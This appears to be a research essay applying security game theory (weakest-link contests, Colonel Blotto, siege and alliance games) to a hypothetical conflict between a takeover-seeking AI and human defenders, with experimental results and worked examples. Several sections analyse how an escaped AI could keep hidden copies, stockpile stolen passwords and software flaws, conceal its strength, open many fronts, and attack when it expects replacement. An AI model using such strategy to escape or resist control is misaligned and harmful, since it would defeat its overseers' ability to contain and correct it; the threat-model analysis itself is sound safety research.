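When security depends on the sum of two people's efforts, or only on the larger effort (best-shot), the person with the higher ratio of benefit to cost, $v_i/c_i$, does all the work and the other free-rides. When it depends on the smaller effort (weakest-link), the person with the lower ratio sets the level of security for both, because the other gains nothing by doing more. For example, an employee who would lose little from a breach and finds security procedures a nuisance can determine how safe everyone else is.

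Varian then considers larger groups. If people differ in how burdensome they find the effort, a larger group is more reliable when efforts add up, but less reliable under the weakest-link rule because it is more likely to include someone who finds the effort very burdensome. New allies therefore strengthen defenders who are pooling money or computing power. But if every ally also gets access to the same sensitive system, each one may make that system less safe.

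The legal remedies differ too. When efforts add up, it is enough to make whoever could have prevented a failure most cheaply pay for it. That doesn't work in general under the weakest-link rule, and Varian recommends a standard of care, with liability only for people who fall short of it. With such a standard, people also know what to expect from each other.

A short final section of the paper adds an attacker and makes the outcome depend on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Varian concludes that if the attacker's costs are higher than the defender's, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the defender's relative costs are higher, the defender has to make as much effort as it can.

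This result is unreliable because Varian assumes that each extra unit of defence adds less protection than the one before. An attacker who cancels those units one at a time does more damage with each successive unit, so a well-supplied attacker might prefer an all-out assault to giving up.

### An experiment with students

Even without an attacker, groups can do badly under the weakest-link rule. The best-known evidence is an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University played up to ten rounds without talking to each other. In each round every student privately chose an effort $e$ from 1 to 7, and then learned the lowest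 choice in the group, $m$. The payment in dollars was

$$0.60 + 0.20\,m - 0.10\,e.$$

If every student chose an effort of 7, each earned $1.30. A student who chose 1 earned $0.70 whatever the others did, and a student who chose 7 earned $0.10 if anyone else chose 1. Everyone choosing 7 was therefore best for each student and for the group, and nobody could gain by free-riding. Even so, by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1, the lowest effort.

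A simplified calculation helps explain their caution. Suppose that everyone chooses either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others will choose it too. A single partner would have to be at least 50% likely to choose 7, while each of 14 others deciding independently would have to be at least about 95% likely to do so.

The students understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7 immediately and 96% did so by the fifth round. When effort became costly again, 84% fell to the lowest level within five rounds despite their recent success. Pairs did much better if they stayed together, and 90% of the students in fixed pairs reached the highest effort within seven rounds. Those who changed partners every round showed no clear trend. Gillet and Van Vugt note that groups of three also tend to do well, and that problems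 start in larger groups.

Other laboratories have reproduced the collapse with groups of 6 to 14. But in *When and Why?*, a survey of this research, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) conclude that such failures are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups cooperate more when effort costs little, when success earns much more than playing safe, or when they have more rounds to experiment. In a related two-player game, letting both players send messages eliminated the failures.

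Human defenders could usually talk to each other, so the original experiment is too pessimistic a model of them. The experiment fits better if the attacker has cut their communications or made them doubt whether messages are real.

### When somebody is looking for the weakness

In a cooperative task, no one searches for a participant's weakest skill, and partners may cover for it. An orchestra with a poor oboist can choose music with an easy oboe part. A company that uses a lopsided AI gives it the work it does well and leaves the rest to people, so the AI's best skills account for most of its value.

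In a conflict, the opponent looks for the weak skill and attacks it. The workers in Kremer's model make mistakes independently of each other, but an opponent tries to cause mistakes where they do the most damage. An average score can then be badly misleading, as it was for KataGo.

An AI's worst skill sets a lower limit on its chances of winning, and its chances fall that low only against opponents who know about the weakness and have the means to exploit it. Human defenders who think an AI is bad at persuasion, for example, may be wrong, or may have no way to make the outcome depend on persuasion.

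Sandler (2006) applied Hirshleifer's rules to alliances, counter-terrorism and the spread of weapons, and found that changing the rule can greatly change which policies make sense. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, put the rules into a common form for conflicts. Two sides compete on $n$ fronts (separate targets or component contests), and a side achieves its aim if it wins at least $m$ of them. That side faces the weakest-link rule if $m = n$, the best-shot rule if $m = 1$, and something in between if it needs a majority.

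The two sides of a conflict can face different rules. If one side must win $m$ of $n$ fronts, the other can stop it by winning $n - m + 1$. With ten fronts, the defenders must hold all ten against an attacker who needs just one, but only one against an attacker who needs all ten. *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) studies a contest between teams in which the attackers' result depends on the highest effort by any member and the defenders' on the lowest.

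### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI would win a contest in computer networks with probability 0.9, one in persuasion with probability 0.6 and one in physical force with probability 0.2. If the three contests are independent, the AI's chances depend heavily on what it has to win and who chooses the contest.

| What decides the conflict | AI's chance of winning |
|---|---|
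| One domain, which the AI picks | 0.90 |
| One domain, which chance picks | 0.57 |
| One domain, which the defenders pick | 0.20 |
| Any one of the three domains | 0.97 |
| At least two of the three | 0.62 |
| Both networks and physical force | 0.18 |
| All three | 0.11 |

The AI has the same skills in every row, so someone who knew those skills perfectly but didn't know which row applied could put its chances anywhere from 11% to 97%.

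Often neither side would be sure of getting its choice. Say the AI picks the domain with probability $s$ and the defenders pick it otherwise. The AI's chance of winning is

$$0.9s + 0.2(1-s) = 0.2 + 0.7s,$$

which reaches one half when $s = 3/7$, or about 0.43. In this example the AI can be slightly worse than the defenders at choosing the battlefield and still have an even chance.

The same formula partly answers whether the strongest or weakest capability matters more. A small improvement in the AI's best domain raises its overall chance by $s$ times that improvement, while the same improvement in its worst domain raises it by $1-s$ times as much. The strongest capability therefore matters more when the AI usually chooses the domain, and the weakest when the defenders usually do. Raising the AI's chance in physical force from 0.2 to 0.4 would lower the $s$ it needs from 0.43 to 0.20.

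The table's most doubtful assumption is that the contests are independent. An AI that had won control of the networks might ground aircraft, misdirect troops or shut down the factories that supply them. If that raised its chance of winning the contest of physical force from 0.2 to 0.6, its chance of winning both would rise from 0.18 to 0.54. The defenders might also learn from losing the first contest and prepare better for the next, which would lower the AI's chance of winning both.

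### Breaking in and holding on

The rule may also change during a conflict. Nobody has observed an AI go through the stages described below, so they are analysis rather than a finding.

While the defenders are trying to keep an intruder out, they may face the weakest-link rule, because the AI needs only one badly protected system. If each of 20 systems has a 95% chance of withstanding the attack (again an invented figure), the chance that all 20 withstand it is 36%.

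Once the AI has taken control of something large, such as a country's infrastructure, the positions may reverse. Suppose it has five needs, such as electricity and spare parts, and can't survive the loss of any one. If each has a 95% chance of lasting through a given month, the chance that all five last is 77% for a month and about 5% for a year. Even an AI that had a good chance of taking control could therefore be unlikely to keep it.

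The AI could improve those odds by arranging backups. With two independent sources for each need, and a month to replace any source it loses, its chance of lasting the year rises to about 86%. The best-shot rule then applies within each need, because one working source is enough, but the AI still has to meet all five needs. These backups serve the same purpose as Brooks's extra wall, and the defenders' best opportunity may come before they are in place.

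The reversal also depends on one defender being able to stop the AI alone. If a single power company can cut off the AI's electricity, that company's decision may be enough. But if the AI's computers are spread across ten countries, and any one country's share is enough to keep it going, then all ten governments have to shut it down. The weakest-link rule then applies to the defenders again, and a government that doubts the other nine will act has little reason to accept the losses from going first.

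## How much does an attacker gain by needing only one breach?

In the examples so far, each side had a fixed chance of winning. In a real conflict both sides also decide how hard to fight, and a defender with more to guard must put in more effort or spread it thinner. Economists study this with a game in which the defender must hold all $n$ fronts (the weakest-link rule) and the attacker needs to win only one (the best-shot rule).

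Each side chooses its efforts without seeing the other's choice, and can't recover them, even if it wins. The defender gets a prize worth $v_D$ if it holds every front. Otherwise the attacker gets a prize worth $v_A$.

### How effort decides a front

A contest success function turns the two efforts on a front into a probability of winning it. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, use a common form. If the attacker spends $x_A$ on a front and the defender spends $x_D$, the defender holds it with probability

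$$\frac{x_D^{\,r}}{x_A^{\,r}+x_D^{\,r}}.$$

The higher $r$ is, the less luck matters. A defender who spends twice as much as the attacker holds the front 67% of the time if $r=1$, 80% if $r=2$ and 97% if $r=5$.

When $r=1$, economists call the contest a lottery, because each unit of effort is like a ticket. When $r$ is infinite, they call it an auction, because the side that puts in more effort always wins, although unlike in an ordinary auction, the loser also uses up its effort. Tricking an employee into revealing a password is more like a lottery, while guessing the password by trying every combination is more like an auction, since the attacker succeeds once it has enough computing power.

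### The price of more fronts

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, solved the lottery version. If $v_D$ is at least $(n-1)v_A$, each side spends the same amount on every front, and the defender outspends the attacker in proportion to their prizes. The defender holds any one front with probability $v_D/(v_A+v_D)$ and all of them with that probability to the power $n$. After subtracting the cost of its effort, it expects to gain

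$$\left(\frac{v_D}{v_A+v_D}\right)^{n+1}\bigl(v_D-(n-1)v_A\bigr).$$

This reaches zero when $v_D=(n-1)v_A$ and stays at zero if the number of fronts grows further. Kovenock and colleagues completed the result by proving that the game has only one equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by switching alone.

Suppose the defender's prize is 200 and the attacker's is 40. The defender then holds each front with probability 5/6.

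| Fronts | Chance that the defender holds them all | Defender's average spending | Defender's expected payoff | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 28 | 139 | 1 |
| 2 | 69% | 46 | 93 | 3 |
| 4 | 48% | 64 | 32 | 8 |
| 6 | 33% | 67 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 | 19% | 39 | 0 | 25 |

Adding three more fronts to the first raises the attacker's chance of success from 17% to 52%, even though its prize is the same and it still wins only one time in six on each front. If it had to win all four fronts, and the defender only one, its chance would be about 2%.

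The defender spends less with ten fronts than with six because it sometimes gives up without a fight. With ten fronts, it spends nothing 44% of the time. It would lose more than it gained on average if it always fought. But if it always gave up, the attacker would make almost no effort, and even a modest defence would be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the defender therefore fights some of the time and gives up the rest.

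A payoff of zero means that fighting leaves the defender no better off, on average, than surrendering at once. The defender with six fronts still holds them all a third of the time. That comparison makes sense for a company deciding how much to spend on security. People defending themselves against an AI that wants to take over the world would probably not surrender to save money, and the formula allows for this if $v_D$ is enormous. But such an AI might have an enormous prize too, and the outcome depends on the ratio between the two.

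An attacker whose effort costs half as much behaves like one whose prize is twice as large. In the four-front game, halving the cost lowers the defender's chance of holding all four fronts from 48% to 26%, and its payoff from 32 to zero. An AI that can cheaply run many copies of itself may have this kind of advantage in computer networks.

Clark and Konrad found that, with enough fronts, the defender's payoff falls to zero even if the defender has an advantage on each one. If each unit of defensive effort in the example were twice as effective, the payoff would reach zero at 11 fronts instead of six.

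### When more force always wins

In the auction version, a defender can't keep to a fixed level of protection, because an attacker who knew that level would spend slightly more on one front and win. Both sides therefore have to be unpredictable.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, showed that the attacker never strikes more than one front. It chooses the front at random and varies the force of its attack. The defender covers every front or none. In one equilibrium, the defender picks a random level of protection and applies it to every front. Against this defense, an attacker who strikes several fronts wins only if its strongest strike beats that level, so the force it put into the others is wasted.

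With prizes of 200 and 40, the defender holds all four fronts 60% of the time and has an expected payoff of 40. With five fronts, its payoff falls to zero. The attacker doesn't attack 80% of the time when there is one front, and 20% of the time when there are four. The defender can't reduce its protection during these quiet periods, because that protection is what deters the attacker.

Real defenders often have a fixed budget that they can't save for anything else. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) describes a version of the auction game in which each side has to keep to its budget on average. A defender with $n$ fronts does exactly as well as it would on a single front if the attacker's budget were $n$ times as large. With five times the attacker's budget, the defender holds a single front 90% of the time, all of four fronts 60% of the time, and all of ten fronts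 25% of the time. To keep its chances constant, it has to increase its budget in proportion to the number of fronts.

The choice between lottery and auction has little effect on how badly extra fronts hurt the defender, but a large effect on how the attacker spreads its effort. In a lottery the attacker strikes every front, because the first bit of effort on a new front adds more to its chances than extra effort on a front it is already attacking. In the four-front example it spends about 13 units. Spreading them evenly gives it a 52% chance of a breach, compared with 44% if it puts them all on one front.

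### Attackers in the laboratory

Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions on 96 undergraduates at Purdue University. Each game had four fronts, and the defender's prize was 200 tokens. Half the students played the lottery version and half the auction version. Every student played 20 rounds with an attacker's prize of 40 tokens and 20 rounds with a prize of 80. In each set of 20, they attacked in half the rounds and defended in the other half, with a new random opponent every round.

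| Version and attacker's prize | Attacker's predicted win rate | Attacker's actual win rate | Attackers who struck at most one front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery, 40 | 52% | 51% | 54% |
| Lottery, 80 | 74% | 68% | 51% |
| Auction, 40 | 40% | 33% | 89% |
| Auction, 80 | 69% | 68% | 81% |

The win rates were fairly close to the predictions. Defenders also behaved roughly as expected. They covered all four fronts between 62% and 92% of the time and often left all of them empty when the attacker's prize was high.

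In the lottery version, attackers should always have struck all four fronts, but they did so only 24% of the time with the low prize and 32% with the high one. More than half the time they struck one front or none. The researchers suggest that putting everything into one front feels natural because one success is enough to win. If so, the students who chose correctly in the auction may not have worked out the best strategy either.

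It's less clear that this habit reduced their earnings much. Kovenock and colleagues estimated that, with the low prize, attackers earned 3.8 tokens by striking one front and 6.7 by striking all four, excluding those who had spent more than twice the predicted amount. With everyone included, the figures were 2.8 and 3.1, and with the high prize, striking one front earned very slightly more.

Both sides spent too much. In the lottery version, average spending was about 20% to 47% above the prediction, and defenders facing the high prize lost 14 tokens a round when they could have broken even by doing nothing. People commonly overspend in experiments like this, perhaps because they enjoy winning.

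The experiment suggests a risk for defenders who learn from human opponents, though it is weak evidence about how an AI would play. If people tend to attack one place at a time even when they should attack everywhere, defences built from experience with them may rely on sending help to the place under attack. An AI might work out that attacking everywhere is better, and have enough copies of itself to do it.

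### An attacker with uneven skills

All the fronts in these games are alike, which leaves out the most important fact about a lopsided AI. The method used for the lottery version also works for unequal fronts. Suppose one unit of the attacker's effort on front $i$ does the work of $a_i$ units of the defender's. In equilibrium, the defender holds that front with probability

$$\frac{v_D}{v_D+a_i v_A},$$

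and its payoff is positive as long as the attacker's chances on the separate fronts add up to less than one. This agrees with the table, where six fronts with a one-in-six chance each bring the payoff to exactly zero.

If the attacker in the four-front example is instead five times as effective on one front and only a fifth as effective on the other three, it breaks through 56% of the time, slightly more often than the evenly skilled attacker. This is the clearest example of the best-skill view, because being weak on three of the four fronts barely hurts an attacker that needs only one success.

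With the same numbers, closing the attacker's best front, for example by disconnecting the vulnerable computers, would cut its chance of success from 56% to 11%. Closing one of its bad fronts would lower that chance only to 54%. A defender who can close just one front therefore needs to know what the AI is good at, and has to be able to do without whatever it closes.

A defender can also gain by moving its resources around. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn, 2026) studies a budget game in which the attacker has a separate, specialized resource for each type of attack, while some defensive resources work against several types. Suppose the attacker has three units for hacking and one for persuasion, while the defender has one unit against hacking and three against persuasion. If the defender's resources are as specialized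 as the attacker's, the paper's formula gives it a 15% chance of stopping both attacks. If it can use all four units against either type, the formula gives it a 27% chance, the same as if it had known the attacker's mix in advance and chosen the best specialized defences.

Some protection covers every front at once. In their survey of these games, Kovenock and Roberson call this an infrastructure investment. A software company, for example, writes a security patch once and sends it to every customer. In the auction game, if the defender could protect all the fronts with the resources needed to protect one, the attacker would lose its advantage completely, however many fronts there were. Real patches protect less than that because some customers don't install them, and the attacker needs to find only one such customer.

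### Repairs, penalties and second attempts

The least realistic assumption for a contest with an AI is that one breach ends the game. Breaking into a company's computers is usually an early step towards a further goal, and the company can often remove the intruder. If the defender in the four-front lottery game keeps its effort the same but can undo 80% of successful attacks before they do lasting harm, its chance of surviving rises from 48% to 87%. The 48% figure is a better guide to attacks that nobody can undo, such as the release of a deadly virus or the escape of an AI that immediately copies itself to computers nobody can find.

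The attacker in these games also has nothing to lose except its effort. In reality, a failed attack might reveal the AI's intentions and get it shut down. In the four-front lottery game, a penalty for failure of about 19, a little under half the value of the attacker's prize, would make attacking a prepared defender unprofitable. But the penalty also gives a reason to fight harder to an attacker that has decided to go ahead. An AI that expects its developers to replace it soon may also have little to lose by attacking.

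An attacker that survives its failures can try again. *Fight or Flight?* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2012) analyses a siege of up to $n$ successive attacks, each won by the side that spends more, as in an auction. The defender has to win every time. It should give up before the first attack if $v_D$ is no more than $(n-1)v_A$, the same threshold as in Clark and Konrad's game. If the attacks could go on forever, it should always give up. If it does fight, its chance of winning each attack rises as the siege goes on, because fewer attacks are left. With three attacks and prizes of 150 for the defender and 50 for the attacker, the defender has a 50% chance of winning the first attack, 75% the second and 83% the third, or 31% overall.

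When 96 students at Chapman University played this game, the defenders were more stubborn than the theory predicted. They won 41% of those three-attack sieges. When the prize was only 100, they should in theory have surrendered immediately, but they fought often enough to win 29%. Both sides also fought harder towards the end, when the attacks should have been getting weaker. The attackers presumably expected to win easily, as the theory predicted. Stubborn defenders can do well against opponents who make only a token effort, but an AI would soon notice that the defenders weren't giving up.

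The siege game doesn't let the defender learn from an attack or repair weaknesses between attacks. If defenders can do that, a long series of attempts is much less hopeless for them than the theory implies. The attacker can learn as well, so the result depends on who learns faster.

### When the AI has to hold everything

An AI with several assets it can't do without is the defender in these games, and the same formulas apply with the AI and the humans swapped.

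In the auction game, an AI with five indispensable assets keeps them all only 10% of the time if its prize is worth as much as its opponents'. For even odds, it would need a prize worth five times as much as theirs, or effort that costs it a fifth as much.

Backups improve the AI's odds. In Kovenock and Roberson's model, a need with $m$ interchangeable sources counts as only $1/m$ of a front. With two sources for each of its five needs, the AI's chance doubles to 20%, and with ten sources for each it is 75%. The opponents have to knock out every source of one need at once, while the AI guards only one source of each need, chosen at random so that nobody knows which. Copying software is much cheaper than building spare power stations, so the AI's chances depend heavily on which of its assets are indispensable.

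The AI would probably face many opponents, while these games have only two players. More opponents mean more attempts, and ten independent attacks with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. But since one success is enough for everybody, each opponent can leave the attacking to others, as Hirshleifer's best-shot rule predicts.

Allies sometimes have a selfish reason to help each other. In a budget game that Paarporn and Marden describe, two allies fight a common opponent on separate fronts, and each wants to keep as much of its own prize as possible. Suppose the prizes are equally valuable, and the weaker ally has one unit of resources, the stronger has four and the opponent has 2.2. The opponent does best by sending two units against the weaker ally, who keeps 25% of its prize on average, and 0.2 against the stronger, who keeps 97.5%. If the stronger ally gives half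 a unit to the weaker, the opponent does best by sending all 2.2 units against the weaker ally. The weaker ally then keeps 34% on average, and the stronger keeps its whole prize.

In the same game, an ally never gains by throwing away resources, but it can sometimes gain by handing the opponent part of what they are fighting over. The opponent then has less reason to attack that ally and turns more of its force on the other. A government fighting an AI could therefore be tempted to betray its neighbours by making a separate deal with the AI.

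## Does the weaker side gain by opening more fronts?

An attacker that needs only one breach gains from every extra front. But one success often doesn't settle a conflict, and the outcome then depends on how much each side holds at the end. Economists study such conflicts with the Colonel Blotto game. Two sides divide fixed forces over $n$ fronts without seeing each other's plans, and whichever side sends more to a front wins it. Each side tries to win as many fronts as it can and gains nothing from forces it holds back.

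The mathematician Émile Borel described the game in 1921. According to Paarporn and Marden, a 1950 memorandum by Gross and Wagner for the US Air Force introduced the name Colonel Blotto and solved the game for unequal forces on two fronts. In 2006, Brian Roberson became the first to solve it for unequal forces on three or more fronts.

### A tenth of the forces

Let $r$ be the weaker side's forces divided by the stronger side's. In Roberson's solution, which Kovenock and Roberson summarize, the weaker side's expected share of the fronts is

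$$\begin{cases} r/2 & \text{if } r \ge 2/n,\\ 0 & \text{if } r \le 1/n. \end{cases}$$

For most of the range in between, Roberson (2010), in *Errata*, a correction to the original paper, gives the share as $2/n - 2/(n^2r)$.

Suppose the stronger side has 100 units and the weaker side has 10. With five fronts, the stronger side can put 20 units on each, twice its opponent's whole force, and the weaker side wins nothing. With 20 fronts, the stronger side has only five units per front on average. In equilibrium, it puts a random amount between zero and ten on each front. The weaker side picks two fronts at random, splits its ten units randomly between them and abandons the other 18. On average it wins one of the two, or 5% of all the fronts.

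The table shows how this weaker side fares as the number of fronts grows. In the last column, the weaker side puts all ten units on one randomly chosen front. The stronger side wins ties but can match ten units on at most ten fronts, so the figure is the weaker side's lowest possible chance of winning its chosen front.

| Fronts | Average share of fronts won | Average number of fronts won | Chance of winning one front by staking everything on it |
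|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 11 | 1.7% | 0.2 | 9% |
| 15 | 4.4% | 0.7 | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 5% | 5 | 90% |

The weaker side's share of the fronts stops rising at 20 fronts, where it is only 5%. If it needed a majority of the 20, it would have no chance, because its opponent could put five units on each front, and beating that on 11 fronts would take more than 55 units. But if winning a single front is enough, opening more fronts keeps helping. A weak AI that only wants to keep a hidden copy of itself running therefore has much more to gain from opening fronts than one that wants to govern.

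Winning a small share of the fronts doesn't necessarily help the weaker side grow, either. Suppose the two sides fight again, with new forces in proportion to the fronts each won. A side that won 5% now has one nineteenth of its opponent's forces instead of one tenth. In the second round it would win only 0.5% of the same 20 fronts, or about 2.6% if it could increase their number to 38. To grow, it would need to get more out of each front than its opponent does, for example by using stolen computers better than their owners did.

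These results assume that the larger force on a front always wins it. Kovenock and Roberson also describe a version, which Friedman solved in 1958, where each front is a lottery and a side's chance of winning it equals its share of the forces there. Both sides then spread their forces evenly over equally valuable fronts, and a weaker side with $r$ times its opponent's forces wins an average share of $r/(1+r)$. Luck helps the weaker side here, but opening more fronts doesn't. With a tenth of its opponent's forces, it wins about 9% of the fronts on average, whether there are five or 500.

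The weaker side can also save up forces instead of opening more fronts. Kovenock and Roberson (2015), in *Generalizations of the General Lotto and Colonel Blotto Games*, explain that the weaker side's share falls below $r/2$ because it has already put all its forces on very few fronts and can't concentrate them further. If each side's forces are limited only on average, the weaker side can stay quiet most of the time and occasionally attack with far more than its usual strength. Its share is then $r/2$ for any number of fronts. An AI that can stockpile stolen passwords and unknown software flaws for months may therefore be dangerous even if the defenders have few fronts to guard.

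### Choosing the number of fronts

In the basic game, neither side can change the number of fronts, $n$. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) adds an earlier stage in which either side can create more. The stronger side never adds fronts, but the weaker side does when their forces are unequal enough. Extra fronts spread the stronger side's forces more thinly, so the weaker side more often has the larger force on a front.

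Roberson's formula shows why there should be a threshold. A side with 60% of its opponent's forces already wins its maximum share, 30%, with four fronts, so a fifth would add nothing. A side with 10% gains from each new front from the eleventh through the twentieth. Adding fronts can only lower the stronger side's share or leave it unchanged, which explains why that side doesn't add any.

The formula counts every front equally, so it can overstate how much the weaker side gains by opening more. If an AI opens a new front by attacking something nobody needs, the defenders can give it up and keep their forces where they were. The AI stretches the defenders only if it threatens something they aren't willing to lose.

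New fronts can even help the other side if one investment, such as a software patch, protects them all. Kovenock and Roberson analyse a game in which only one player can buy such protection and both can keep any resources they don't use. Suppose each front is worth 10 and the player can get six units of protection on every front for a total cost of 12. By their formula, this player expects to gain 3 per front with four fronts and 4.8 per front with ten, while the opponent expects to gain nothing in either case. An AI that attacks a thousand companies through the same software flaw may have opened very few fronts in this sense, and would stretch the defenders much less than if it used a thousand different flaws.

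### Boxes and tokens

In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011), 128 Purdue undergraduates played the game in pairs, with eight boxes as the fronts. One student in each pair had 200 tokens to divide among the boxes and the other had 120, and students kept the same role throughout. Everyone played 15 rounds in which the larger number of tokens won a box and 15 rounds in which each box was a lottery. Half of the students met a randomly chosen opponent each round, and the other half always faced the same person.

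When the larger force always won, the weaker players were predicted to win 30% of the boxes, and they won 29%. In the lottery version, they were predicted to win 37.5% and won 36%. The weaker players' choices were also roughly in line with the theory when the larger force always won. They often gave up on some boxes completely to fight harder for others, which the researchers call guerrilla warfare. The stronger players usually put something in every box. In the lottery version, the theory predicted that each side would divide its tokens equally, but fewer than half of the individual choices matched the predicted number.

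The students weren't as unpredictable as they should have been. When the larger force won and opponents changed every round, the stronger players left the number of tokens in a box unchanged between rounds 52% of the time. They tended to repeat a choice that had just won. The figure fell to 18% against a fixed opponent, who could notice such habits. For the weaker players, it fell from 36% to 24%. Players who varied their choices less also tended to earn less. An AI with records of human defenders' past decisions could exploit such habits, but the defenders could avoid this by letting a random number generator choose which systems to check.

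The experiment supports Roberson's solution but provides little evidence on whether opening more fronts helps. The students couldn't add boxes, and under Roberson's solution, the weaker players, who had 60% of their opponents' tokens, should have won 30% of the boxes whether there were four or 80. A better test would give one side a tenth of the tokens and compare five boxes with 20.

### Fronts that suit one side

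A lopsided AI's forces would count for more on some fronts than on others. Vu and Loiseau (2021), in *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism*, allow for this by giving each front $i$ two numbers of its own. If the defenders put $x_D$ units there and the attacker puts $x_A$, the defenders win when

$$x_D > q_i x_A - p_i.$$

Here $q_i$ is the number of defending units that one attacking unit is worth on that front, and $p_i$ is the defenders' head start there, such as guards already in place.

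Suppose an AI has ten units, and the defenders have 100 and no head start. To be sure of holding a front, the defenders need enough units there to match all ten of the AI's. If every unit is equally effective, they need ten per front, or 50 for five fronts. The AI would have to open six more fronts before the defenders could no longer cover them all.

Now suppose that each of the AI's units is worth five defending units on one front, a computer network, and a fifth of a unit on each of the other four, which are physical. Covering the network takes 50 units and covering each physical front takes two, for a total of 58, so the defenders can still hold everything. But if the AI opens one more network front, the total rises to 108, which is more than the defenders have. The AI would have to open 22 more physical fronts to exceed their supply.

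The defenders could hold both network fronts by putting 50 units on each, but that would leave none for the physical fronts, where even a clumsy AI could then win. Great skill in one domain can thus make an AI more dangerous in the domains where it is weak, because countering that skill uses up the defenders' forces. This partly supports the best-skill view. However, the effect depends on defenders being able to move between domains, and a police officer who can't secure a network would stay at the physical front.

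By the same reasoning, if human defenders are the weaker side, they gain more by opening a new front in a domain where the AI is clumsy than in one where it excels. The AI needs far more resources to cover a front where it is clumsy.

*Managing asymmetric conflict* (Dunne, Garcia-Alonso and colleagues, 2006) models a related advantage for the weaker side. A challenger with few resources, such as a guerrilla group fighting a government, can move second and attack in a way that its opponent's earlier investments don't protect against. An AI that studied a country's defences before acting would have this advantage. People resisting an AI already in power might also have it if the AI had built its defences mainly against hackers.

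Forces that a side commits in advance are less useful when the other side can see them. Paarporn and Marden describe a game in which one player places part of its forces publicly and keeps the rest flexible, and both sides have to keep to their budgets only on average. If that player has twice its opponent's forces, it wins 75% of the total value by keeping them all flexible, 73% by placing half in advance, and 50% by placing them all in advance. With equal forces, it would win half the value by staying flexible and nothing by placing everything in advance. Fixed defences are often cheaper than flexible ones, so a mixture may still be the best choice, because the large loss comes from having no reserve that can move.

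### Allies facing the same opponent

Human defenders would include many governments and companies, each mostly concerned with its own fronts. As in Paarporn and Marden's example, a gift from a strong ally to a weak one can help both by drawing their common opponent away from the giver. Kovenock and Roberson (2008), in *Coalitional Colonel Blotto Games with application to the economics of alliances*, proved that this can happen even when nobody can enforce a promise of repayment. The giver must have more forces than its ally, by a margin sufficiently larger than any difference in the value of what the two are defending.

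The opponent must also see the gift before it divides its own forces. If it has already made its plans or doesn't notice, the giver is just weaker than before. For example, a large software company that lends security engineers to a small water utility might want an attacking AI to know about the loan, although defenders usually prefer to keep their arrangements secret. The gift also diverts the AI's forces only if they are limited, because an AI that can run enough copies of itself to attack both the company and the utility at full strength doesn't have to choose between them.

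Kovenock and Roberson suggest that their model could explain why the United States sent the Soviet Union roughly $9 billion to $11 billion in aid in the four years after Germany invaded in 1941, apparently without expecting repayment. That is possible, but the United States also had a simpler reason to help. A German victory in the east would have freed troops to fight in the west, and the model has no later stage in which that could happen.

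Allies can also influence the opponent by announcing their plans. *When showing your hand pays off* (Chandan, Paarporn and Marden, 2020) models a contest in which a player may publicly commit forces to one front before the fighting starts. The opponent then either matches those forces and takes the front, or gives it up and uses its forces elsewhere. When there are only two players, the weaker one never gains by making such a commitment, so a weak AI facing a united opponent should keep its plans secret.

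When two allies face a common opponent, one of them can sometimes gain from an announcement. In an example calculated with the paper's formulas, the opponent has 100 units, the first ally has 60 and the second has 75, and each ally defends fronts worth 100 in total. With no announcement, the opponent does best by sending 67 units against the first ally and 33 against the second. The first ally then keeps 45% of the value of its fronts on average, and the second keeps 78%.

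Now the first ally announces that it has put 30 units on a single front worth 19. The opponent gives up that front, because the 30 units needed to match the first ally would win about 20 in value from the second. It sends 43 units against the first ally and 57 against the second. The first ally's share rises slightly, to 47%, while the second's falls to 62%. The announcement has mostly moved the damage to the second ally, and the two allies together are worse off. A company that advertises its strong defences against an AI may likewise move the damage to its competitors.

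### Which side is weaker?

An AI that has just escaped its developers' control would probably be the weaker side in most respects. It might have some stolen computing power and a little money, while its opponents had nearly everything else. Opening many fronts would then make sense, particularly in computer networks, where it can attack thousands of targets with little effort. But if its effective forces were a thousandth of the defenders', then under Roberson's formula it can expect to win no fronts unless there are more than a thousand, and never more than 0.05% of them. That could be enough to survive, but it would need some other way to grow.

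If an AI had already seized much of the world's infrastructure, people would be the weaker side and would have reason to open more fronts. They would be well placed to do so, since workers can refuse orders or damage equipment in many places at once. Winning 5% of these fronts wouldn't defeat the AI unless those fronts included something it couldn't do without. People would strain the AI most by making it use its scarcest resources. It could respond to a thousand more cyberattacks by running more copies of itself, but it would need robots or cooperative human mechanics to fix a thousand broken pumps.

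Both sides in these models know how strong the other is. In a real conflict, an AI could hide how many computers it controlled and how many people worked for it. Defenders might then keep trying to limit the number of fronts after they had become the weaker side, because they still believed they were the stronger one.

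## How well does attacking an enemy's weakness work in war?

Military writers taught the main lesson of the Colonel Blotto game long before anyone analysed it mathematically. Sunzi (or Sun Tzu), in *Weak Points and Strong*, a chapter of the Chinese treatise *The Art of War* from about 400 BC, told generals to hide where they intended to fight. The enemy then has to guard many places, and if he sends reinforcements everywhere, he will be weak everywhere. Sunzi wrote that an army should avoid what is strong and strike what is weak, just as water flows from high ground to low.

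He also explained how to choose the battlefield. A general can draw out an enemy sheltering behind high walls by attacking another place that the enemy has to rescue. As with opening new fronts, this works only if the general can reach something the enemy isn't willing to lose.

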